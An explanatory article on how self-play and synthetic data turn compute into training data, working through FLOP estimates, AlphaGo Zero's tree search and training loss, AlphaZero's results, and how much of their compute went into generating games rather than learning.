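# How self-play and synthetic data turn compute into training data

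## What does it mean to turn compute into training data?

Turning compute into training data means paying for computation that produces examples for an AI system to learn from. Most AI systems in use today learn from examples, and for a long time people supplied nearly all of them by writing text that ended up on the web, labelling photographs, or playing games whose moves someone recorded. Some systems now learn from examples that programs generate. A program plays a board game against a copy of itself and learns from the games. A language model writes text that engineers use to train a later model, or a model attempts a mathematics problem many times and learns from the attempts that a checking program accepts. Whether the examples are worth the money depends on what they contain and how well they are checked.

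### Networks, training and FLOP

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. The network takes in a list of numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, layer after layer, and produces an output. One such run is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change the weights. A language model takes in text split into word fragments called tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write a paragraph, it runs roughly one forward pass per token, adding each chosen token to the input for the next pass. A network that plays Go takes in a board position and outputs probabilities for the possible moves.

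During training, a program also compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This shift is called a gradient update, and training consists of a very large number of them.

Training data consists of examples, and the right answers in them can come from several places. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes three ways of learning. In supervised learning, people attach the answers, as they did for the millions of photographs in ImageNet. Language models mostly get their answers from the text itself, since the next word is already on the page. Reinforcement learning, which the textbook says "finds its own data", needs no answers in advance. The system acts, its surroundings return a score,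 and actions that scored well become more likely.

Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. It is a total, like kilometres driven, rather than a speed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rules of thumb that a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes about 6.

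The 2 is easy to see. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, spells out. The 6 comes from the backward half of training, which involves two calculations of the same size as the forward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, goes through them for a single layer with *n* weights:

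- the forward pass costs 2*n* FLOP;
- finding how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the error signal can travel further back, costs another 2*n*;
- finding how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that the update can change them, costs 2*n* again.

For a whole training run this gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

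The same arithmetic gives the compute a model needs to generate training data. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a network of GPT-3's size could generate 300 billion tokens with about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train an equally large network on them. This assumes every token is worth keeping. If a check rejects nine in ten attempts, each surviving token takes 20 FLOP per parameter to produce, more than three times the compute needed to train on it.

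Both rules are approximations because they leave out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra computation equals the basic 2N when the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the network's width, which is the count of numbers it carries forward for each token. For a width of 10,000, that is about 120,000 tokens, so the rules work well for a page of text but poorly for a very long chain of reasoning. If a network uses only some of its weights for each token, N should count only those weights.

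### Compute and data as separate inputs

People who write about AI progress usually list compute and data separately. For example, OpenAI's 2018 analysis of how much compute well-known AI systems had used began with three drivers of progress: better algorithms, data, and the compute available for training. OpenAI charted compute largely because it is easy to measure, while the other two are difficult to track.

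Kaplan and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained many language models while varying compute, the amount of data and the size of the network, and found that performance improved smoothly with each factor as long as the other two were not bottlenecks. Doubling the data, for instance, cut the prediction error by about 6 percent. The data was a fixed stock of human writing, made up of some 20 million documents linked in Reddit posts that other users had upvoted. Training on more tokens took more compute, since C ≈ 6ND, but more compute could not add documents to the dataset.

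OpenAI's list already counts both "supervised data" and "interactive environments" as data. An environment is a simulated setting with tasks, permitted actions and some way of scoring the result, such as a Go board with its rules. It contains no examples until somebody uses compute to run it. It can then produce as many as the available compute allows, though the list doesn't address how good they will be.

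Asking how much of AI progress is due to compute and how much to data assumes that the two are separate inputs. That assumption was awkward even before models began making their own data. OpenAI's chart of rising compute starts with AlexNet, the network behind a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and shows a 300,000-fold increase from there to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the same breakthrough to show what a large hand-labelled dataset made possible. The size of that dataset is also a factor in OpenAI's estimate of AlexNet's compute, which multiplies 1.2 million images by 90 passes through the dataset and by the FLOP needed per image, for a total of a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

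Data that a model makes for itself is even harder to classify as either data or compute. A Go simulator would fall under data in OpenAI's list, but recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes "synthetic data generation" in training compute, which it treats as a rough indicator of what a model can do.

### The loop: generate, check, train, repeat

An ordinary computer program can pick two random numbers, multiply them, and print the problem with its answer, such as 34 × 7 = 238. It can do this millions of times with very little compute and no mistakes. The output is synthetic data, which means training examples produced by a program or model rather than collected from people or the world. A network that trains on it can learn to multiply. This is of limited use, though, because the program that generated the data could already multiply.

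The program can also stop early and leave the network to produce the rest of the training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tried this with a tiny language model of 14 million parameters. They first trained it on correct, worked-out multiplications of numbers with up to five digits. After that, they supplied only problems, without answers. In each round, one of the two numbers grew by one digit, and the model's answers became the training data for the next round.

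Without filtering, this failed. After seven rounds the model got only 13.7 percent of six-digit by six-digit problems right, because each round trained on the mistakes of the one before. So the researchers trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed on it. On problems of five digits by six, single models were right 31 percent of the time on average, while the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3 percent of the time. Voting helps because models that get a problem wrong tend to give different wrong answers. It cannot catch an error that all the copies share, and these models all tended to skip steps, which made most wrong answers too short. A second filter therefore discarded answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. With both filters, the model was nearly perfect on six-digit problems by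 round seven and on nine-digit ones by round 31. A faster schedule reached ten digits in 19 rounds.

The researchers gave the model no correct answers to problems beyond five digits, but they did supply the starting examples, the order of difficulty and the two filters, and they used five training runs instead of one. Filtering is not always needed. On an easier task, addition with the digits written in reverse, the same model went from 16 digits to about 100 without it.

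The procedure has four steps, and every method discussed below is a variation on it:

1. Generate candidates: answers, games, documents or proofs.
2. Check them, or improve them.
3. Train on the result with gradient updates.
4. Repeat with the updated model as the generator.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) describes the first two steps as exploring and then selecting. Randomness in the model's output provides variety, and a signal from outside the model identifies what is worth learning. Neither is much use alone. The combination can work because judging an answer is often far easier than producing one. For example, finding a route through a maze may take a long search, but checking that a proposed route reaches the exit only requires following it.

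The simplest way to use the check in training, as in the multiplication experiment, is to filter out failed attempts and train on the rest as if a person had written them. Reinforcement learning instead uses the result of the check in the gradient update, making good attempts more likely and bad ones less likely, so the model also learns from the failures.

A third option is to improve the candidates before training on them. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) did this for the board game Hex. A network played against itself to produce positions. In each position, a slower search looked many moves ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice, and the network then trained to imitate the search. A better network also improved the search. When guided by a trained network, the search won 97 percent of its games against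 the same search without one. Because the search was slow, the method spent most of its running time making the dataset.

### Three forms of the loop

Self-play, the form that Anthony and colleagues used, means training a system on games or tasks in which it faces copies of itself. The current network generates the data by playing both sides, and the rules of the game check it by determining which moves are legal and who has won. Search may improve the moves. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) treats AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, as another system that works this way, with a network learning from its own search.

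In the second form, a language model writes text to train another model or its own next version. When the model writing the text is the stronger of the two, this is called distillation. van Duijn and colleagues list several ways to check the text: removing near-duplicates, applying format rules, filtering out incoherent text, and having a second model score it. None of these checks can establish whether a paragraph is true, and sometimes the only safeguard is that the model writing the text knows more than the model being trained on it.

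The third form is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which usually has a much more reliable check. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on building such tasks automatically, describes one round of training. The training program draws a question, and the model generates a batch of complete attempts at solving it, called rollouts. A verifier, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker, returns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The update then makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that scored 1. A person or a program has to supply the question and the verifier, but nobody has to write out a solution.

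The three overlap. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-play" for language models that propose tasks, solve them and evaluate the results, which includes much of what others would call reinforcement learning. The paper surveys this work and finds it concentrated in fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Researchers have done much less with creative writing or scientific hypotheses, where there is no such check and judges may reasonably disagree.

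## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn without human games?

Programs have learned by playing against themselves since the 1950s, but the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo Zero started from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in October 2017, started from random moves and a simulator of the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

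### Earlier self-play

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Both judged positions by adding up weighted features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta's stayed fixed during a game. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. If Alpha fell behind too often, usually three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights in case they had stopped improving.

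Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights by comparing two scores for a position. It got the first by adding up the position's weighted features, and the second by looking several moves ahead and working backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. The look-ahead score was usually more reliable, so the program changed the weights to bring the first score closer to it. AlphaGo Zero relies on the same idea. Samuel still had to supply a list of 38 features for the program to choose from.

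Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, replaced the weighted features with a neural network that estimated the outcome of a backgammon game. After each move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the result. After 200,000 games against itself, a network given only the raw board was about as strong as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input. With those and more training, TD-Gammon lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

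Tesauro thought the dice had helped because they forced the program into many different positions. Without dice, a program might keep playing the same few kinds of game and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. Tesauro therefore expected self-play in chess or Go to need some added randomness.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the original AlphaGo learned first from human games. Its developers trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from games on the KGS online server, until it predicted the human player's next move 57 percent of the time. They then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and the improved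 copy beat the original network in more than 80 percent of games.

AlphaGo started from human games, but one of its two networks also needed data from self-play. This was the "value network", which estimated who was winning. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share one result, so when the network trained on human games, it memorised how particular games had ended. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on just one position from each. The error on new games fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training games.

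### AlphaGo Zero's network and search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, merged the two networks into one and gave it random starting weights. The input is the current board with the seven positions before it, and the network has two outputs:

- **p**, a probability for each of 362 possible moves (the 361 points on the board, plus passing);
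- *v*, a forecast of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

In symbols, (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*), where *s* is the position.

AlphaGo Zero doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first explores possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of positions over 1,600 simulations. For each move in the tree, the program stores a prior probability *P* from the network, the number of visits *N*, and the average value *Q* of the positions that simulations reached after that move. One simulation goes like this:

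1. **Select.** Start at the current position and follow the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on, until reaching a position that the tree doesn't yet contain.
2. **Evaluate.** Run one forward pass on the new position. The output **p** supplies the priors for the moves available there, and *v* is an estimate of who is winning.
3. **Back up.** Return along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including *v* in its average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

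The most promising move *a* in position *s* is the one with the largest *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *U*(*s*, *a*), where

*U*(*s*, *a*) = *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(total visits to all moves in *s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and slowly grows while the search tries others, so the search eventually returns even to neglected moves. The constant *c* scales the bonus.

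After the simulations, the program converts the visit counts at the current position into probabilities, called **π**. Each move's probability is proportional to its visit count *N* raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature setting. At τ = 1, a move with 70 percent of the visits gets a probability of 70 percent. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 100 percent. AlphaGo Zero uses τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, which makes the openings vary, and a τ close to zero after that. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25 percent, so that the search may try any move. This randomness supplies the variety that TD-Gammon got from dice, though self-play data can still have gaps.

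### A toy position

Suppose Black has two possible moves, A and B. The network gives A a probability of 80 percent and B 20 percent. A captures a stone, but White can answer with a bigger capture. The network rates the position at +0.1 for Black right after A, and at −0.5 after White's capture. Assume that every later simulation through A also returns −0.5, and that every simulation through B returns +0.3. With *c* = 1 and no noise, the first ten simulations are as follows.

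| Simulation | *Q* + *U* for A | *Q* + *U* for B | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, higher prior) | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | A | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.20 + 0.38 = 0.18 | 0 + 0.28 = 0.28 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.20 + 0.46 = 0.26 | 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | −0.20 + 0.53 = 0.33 | 0.30 + 0.13 = 0.43 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | −0.20 + 0.60 = 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.11 = 0.41 | B | +0.3 |
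| 7 | −0.20 + 0.65 = 0.45 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | A | −0.5 |
| 8 | −0.30 + 0.53 = 0.23 | 0.30 + 0.11 = 0.41 | B | +0.3 |
| 9 | −0.30 + 0.57 = 0.27 | 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39 | B | +0.3 |
| 10 | −0.30 + 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39 | B | +0.3 |

A ends up with three visits and B with seven, so the search has changed the network's 80 to 20 preference for A into a 70 to 30 preference for B. With the same numbers and the full 1,600 simulations, A would get about 40 visits, or 2.5 percent of the total.

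The program now plays a move and continues to the end of the game. It stores each position as a training example with two targets: the search probabilities **π** and the winner *z*, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. Gradient updates then reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖θ‖².

The first part penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third penalises large weights θ, where *k* is a small constant. If the network had forecast *v* = 0.2 in the toy position and Black went on to win, the first part would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With the ten-simulation target, the second would be −(0.3 × ln 0.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.2), or about 1.19. An update would raise the forecast, lower the probability of A and raise that of B.

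### Why the search makes better data than the network

The same network produced both the 80 percent for A and the −0.5 that counted against it. The damage from White's reply is much easier to recognise once the reply is on the board than when the network has to foresee it. Search uses this difference by applying the rules to find the positions that can follow and having the network rate them one at a time. Training then teaches the network to produce in one forward pass the answer that took the search 1,600 passes, and the better network improves the next search, as in Anthony and colleagues' Hex program. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) treats this cycle as a case of policy improvement, the standard reinforcement learning term for deriving a better way of choosing actions from the current one.

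Search made the final version of AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Silver and colleagues rated programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search, while its network alone, always playing the move with the highest probability, scored 3,055. After 40 days of learning to imitate the search, the network was still far weaker than the search it guided, so the search could still produce moves worth learning from.

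However, search improves on the network only if the value estimates are accurate enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains. If the network had rated the position after White's capture at +0.5, more simulations would only have strengthened the preference for A. Averaging over many positions reduces the problem somewhat because the errors tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs instead pass the best score back up the tree, so one badly overrated position can decide the move, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in the first paper on AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

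Averaging the network's values can't correct a mistake that the network makes everywhere, but the winner *z* can, because it is determined by the rules rather than the network's estimates. This matters most at the start, when the network's weights are random, its values are meaningless, and the results of finished games are the only reliable information. Once the network has learned from these results to recognise won and lost positions, its values can guide the search.

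AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it to generate training data. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it as the generator of self-play games only if it won more than 55 percent. An equally strong challenger would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty. The test resembles Samuel's Alpha and Beta, except that Alpha needed to win only one game. The best network produced games in batches of 25,000, and training used positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. Because the opponent was always equally strong, the games got harder as the player improved. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls this a natural curriculum.

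### The two training runs

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. At the end of the run, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol games. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

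During these three days, the program rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later came to prefer some variations that nobody had known. It learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early, but the program learned them surprisingly late.

For the second run, Silver and colleagues doubled the network's depth and trained it, again from random weights, for 40 days on 29 million games. They compared the result with the earlier versions in a tournament with five seconds per move.

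| Program | Human games in training? | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online in 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | No | 5,185 |

Master was the strongest program before AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points higher, which gives it an expected win rate of roughly 86 percent against Master. It won 89 games in a 100-game match between the two, with two hours per player.

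### Human games against self-made games

In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the program was strong because it was not limited by human knowledge. The two lopsided matches are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because AlphaGo Zero differed from its opponents in other ways.

AlphaGo Zero also used a different network design from AlphaGo Lee. To measure the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained four versions of the network on the same two million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. Switching to a newer type of network from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. Because the training games were the same, the data cannot explain these gains.

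Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started from a network trained on human games, took hand-made features as input, and helped judge positions by playing quick games to the end with a simple move-picker, as AlphaGo Lee had. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 89–11 result, so it doesn't prove that starting from human games did lasting harm.

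A third comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the data's source. Silver and colleagues took the network design from the three-day run and trained it on human games from the KGS server, with the human's move as the policy target and the winner as the value target. This human-trained network predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, and the self-taught network predicted 49.0 percent. But when each network guided a search in play, the self-taught player was stronger within 24 hours of training and kept improving. The self-taught network may also have judged positions better. The paper's table lists its error in predicting the winners of the professional games as 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, although a sentence in the main text gives the opposite ranking.

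This is strong evidence that a program can become superhuman at Go without human games, and that predicting human moves well is a different skill from winning. It is less clear why the self-play data was better. The KGS games came from amateurs, and each position included only the move the player chose, while each self-play position came with move probabilities from 1,600 simulations. The set of human games also stayed the same size, while compute kept adding new and better self-play games. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their quantity.

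### What the programmers supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it did not learn without human knowledge. Silver and colleagues list four things that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game:

1. **The rules.** The program has a perfect simulator, which supplies the legal moves, the position that each one leads to and the result of a finished game. Games stop after 722 moves at the latest.
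2. **A scoring method.** Human players stop when they agree on who controls which area, and human scoring rules don't give a clear result if a game ends before that. The program uses Tromp-Taylor scoring, which always does.
3. **The shape of the board.** The network takes its input as a 19-by-19 image.
4. **Symmetry.** Rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing that matters, so each position yields eight training examples. Swapping the colours also changes nothing, apart from the bonus points that White gets for moving second.

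Learning without human games depends on the first item. The simulator serves as both environment and verifier, and it is fast and never wrong. The list covers only knowledge about Go, but the researchers also chose a network design that had worked well on images and tuned the search settings automatically.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero was a test of how much of this was specific to Go. Chess and shogi have draws, pieces that move in different ways, and rules that depend on where a piece stands. In the final paper, which appeared in *Science* in December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe four main changes from AlphaGo Zero:

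- The network forecasts the expected result, counting a draw as 0, where AlphaGo Zero's forecast only a win or a loss.
- The program makes no use of symmetry, since a chessboard looks different after a rotation. In Go, this meant giving up the eightfold supply of examples.
- The latest network always generates the games, without having to beat the previous best first.
- All three games share one set of settings, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the gradient updates.

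The researchers trained a separate network for each game, and each started from random weights.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer chess champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer shogi champion | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games |

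The training times are short because 5,000 TPUs generated games in parallel. According to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues, training used 44 million games for chess and 24 million for shogi, with 800 simulations per move.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess under several match conditions. In the 2017 paper, it had 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, but each program had a fixed minute per move. For the final paper, the researchers gave both programs three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. They also played matches from common human openings, against a newer version of Stockfish, and against a version with a strong library of prepared openings. AlphaZero won every match. It examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, but the two ran on different kinds of hardware, so it is hard to compare how much computation each used.

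The Go result is more modest because the opponent was the three-day AlphaGo Zero, not the 40-day version that had beaten Master. It still shows that a program can learn without the extra examples from symmetry if it plays enough games. The 2017 paper reports a similar score, 60 wins in 100 games, after training on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for its opponent.

### Learning without tree search

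Tree search generated the training data in all these runs, but newer experiments have managed without it. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program called QZero from random play without search. As in TD-Gammon, training moves the network's estimate for one position towards its estimates for the next. This fails while the estimates are still random, so Liu and Wang first trained the network only on the final results of games. After five months on seven ordinary graphics cards, QZero had reached about the level of the original AlphaGo.

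Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used games small enough for a perfect solver to provide the correct answers, including Connect Four and Hex on a 7-by-7 board. Their program looks one move ahead and uses the best value it finds there as the training target. With the same number of training examples, it learned more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero, using much less computation. Tree search still helped turn those values into strong moves during play. The largest game they tried was Go on a 9-by-9 board, so the experiment doesn't show whether looking one move ahead would have been enough for AlphaGo Zero.

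## How much of their compute went into making data?

Almost all of the compute went into making data. In AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run, about 99.7 percent of the compute went into playing games and the rest into learning from them. DeepMind's papers don't give this split, but they contain nearly all the numbers needed to estimate it. The split matters outside Go because AlphaGo Zero is the last point on OpenAI's chart of rising AI compute.

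### Forward passes for playing and for learning

AlphaGo Zero used the same network design for playing and learning, so the size of the network cancels out and it is enough to count forward passes. In self-play, each simulation of the tree search takes about one forward pass. If an average game lasts 200 moves, the three-day run needed

4.9 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 1.57 trillion forward passes.

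For learning, Silver and colleagues used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. With the backward half of training included, each position costs about three forward passes. Learning therefore took the equivalent of

700,000 batches × 2,048 positions × 3 ≈ 4.3 billion forward passes.

Self-play took about 365 times as much compute as training. The same calculation gives similar results for the 40-day run and for the Go run in the 2017 AlphaZero paper.

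| | AlphaGo Zero, three days | AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaZero, Go (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 21 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Forward passes for playing | 1.57 trillion | 9.28 trillion | 3.36 trillion |
| Training batches | 700,000 of 2,048 | 3.1 million of 2,048 | 700,000 of 4,096 |
| Learning, in forward passes | 4.3 billion | 19 billion | 8.6 billion |
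| Share spent on playing | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The search accounts for nearly all of this compute. If AlphaGo Zero had played its 4.9 million games with a single forward pass per move, self-play would have taken about 1 billion forward passes, or 19 percent of the total, but the games would have been much weaker. The programmers chose to put a lot of compute into each example to improve its quality.

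Self-play systems could also succeed without training on every example they generated. At 200 moves per game, AlphaZero's Go run produced about 4.2 billion positions, but its training batches held only 2.9 billion, so at least 30 percent of the positions were never used for training.

### How far off the estimate could be

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost? (2018)*, a blog post that estimates the price of repeating the experiment, assumes 211 moves per game. AlphaGo Zero resigned games it was clearly losing, which shortened them and saved compute. The researchers turned resignation off in 10 percent of games to check how often the program gave up games it could have won.

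The estimated number of forward passes per move may also be too high. After each move, the program kept the part of the search tree that was still relevant and its visit counts. If those inherited visits counted towards the 1,600, each move needed fewer new simulations. A simulation that reaches the end of a game needs no forward pass, because the rules determine the result. In the 40-day run, the program also recognised positions it had reached through a different order of moves, which probably saved some more forward passes.

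These corrections would have to be very large to change the conclusion. The estimate of 1.57 trillion forward passes would have to be almost four times too high for the share of compute spent on playing in the three-day run to fall below 99 percent.

The calculation also leaves out the 400-game tests of new networks, of which the three-day run had about 700. If the test games had the same length and number of simulations as the self-play games, they took about 90 billion forward passes, or 21 times the compute used for learning. With the tests included, roughly 94 percent of the compute went to self-play, 5 percent to testing and 0.3 percent to learning. The tests produced no training examples, but they determined which network would generate the next ones, so it would be reasonable to count them as part of making the data.

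AlphaGo Zero also appears to have used far more hardware for self-play than for learning. Its learning ran on 64 graphics processors. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that self-play used about 6,380 TPUs, based on 0.4 seconds of search per move and an assumed four TPUs per machine. At March 2018 prices, renting those TPUs would have cost about $3 million for the three-day run and about $35 million for the 40-day run.

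For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks, though the final version of their paper gives the second figure as 16. The two generations run at different speeds, so chip counts don't give the exact split of FLOP, but in both versions far more chips generated games than trained the networks.

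Self-play can use this many chips because the games don't depend on each other, so thousands of machines can play at once. Gradient updates have to run in sequence, since each one starts from the weights the previous one produced. OpenAI said such limits on parallel work had been a major constraint on the size of earlier training runs, and cited AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as the most visible examples of overcoming them.

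### The 300,000-fold rise

In OpenAI's chart, training compute rises 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which means it doubled every 3.4 months. The chart puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

That total must include self-play, as a rough calculation for the 40-day run shows. Most of the network's weights are in 78 layers with 589,824 weights each, and the network applies every one of these weights at all 361 points of the board. At 2 FLOP per weight per point, one forward pass takes about 33 billion FLOP. The run's total is then:

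- about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for playing;
- about 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for learning.

The figure for playing is about twice OpenAI's total, which is a reasonable match because OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two to three. The figure for learning is too small by a factor of more than 200.

The chart therefore compares two different kinds of total. AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP went entirely into learning. People did a great deal of work to make its data, taking and labelling photographs, but human labour isn't counted in FLOP. Computers did the equivalent work for AlphaGo Zero, so its total includes that work. Compute for learning alone rose about 1,300-fold between the two systems, doubling roughly every six months.

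Self-play did not create the whole trend. OpenAI's estimates also include Google's 2016 neural translation system, which learned from collected text. OpenAI estimates that training it took about 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 14,000 times AlexNet's total. That is a doubling about every three and a half months over four years, almost the same pace as the full chart. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI scaled it up from a smaller experiment, knowing only that the production system had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it once instead of ten times. Across that range, the increase since AlexNet runs from about 4,000-fold to 44,000-fold.

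So training compute was also growing very fast for systems trained on collected data. Self-play matters most in the last part of the chart, where AlphaGo Zero used more than 20 times as much compute as the translation system.

### Keeping two totals

One remedy is to report compute for gradient updates separately from compute for making the data. Readers can then compare the gradient-update totals of a system that learned from collected examples and one that made its own. These totals may also vary less than the totals for making data, because the compute needed to make an example depends heavily on the method, which can use one forward pass per move or 1,600.

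Update compute alone is a poor measure of what it takes to build a system. AlphaGo Zero couldn't have learned superhuman Go from 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of updates without its self-play games, and nobody already had a collection of games like them. Separate totals show how much compute went into generating the data and how much went into learning from it.

Whether the total includes the compute used to make data can even reverse a conclusion about the pace of progress. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 analysis in which Alex Lyzhov argued that growth in training compute had stalled, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. But GPT-3 learned from text that people had written, so its 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP went into learning. If only the compute used for learning is counted,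 GPT-3 used about 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

### AlphaGo as an outlier

Sevilla and colleagues' dataset covers 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and includes only the compute used in each system's final training run. For most systems released after 2010, this compute doubled about every six months. A smaller group of very large models, starting with the original AlphaGo in late 2015, began at 100 to 1,000 times that trend, and their compute then doubled about every ten months.

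The researchers suggest that large companies with bigger budgets broke the earlier trend. Self-play could also partly explain why the AlphaGo programs broke it, because it let DeepMind spend such a budget without first collecting more human games. It can't explain the whole group, which also includes language models trained on human text.

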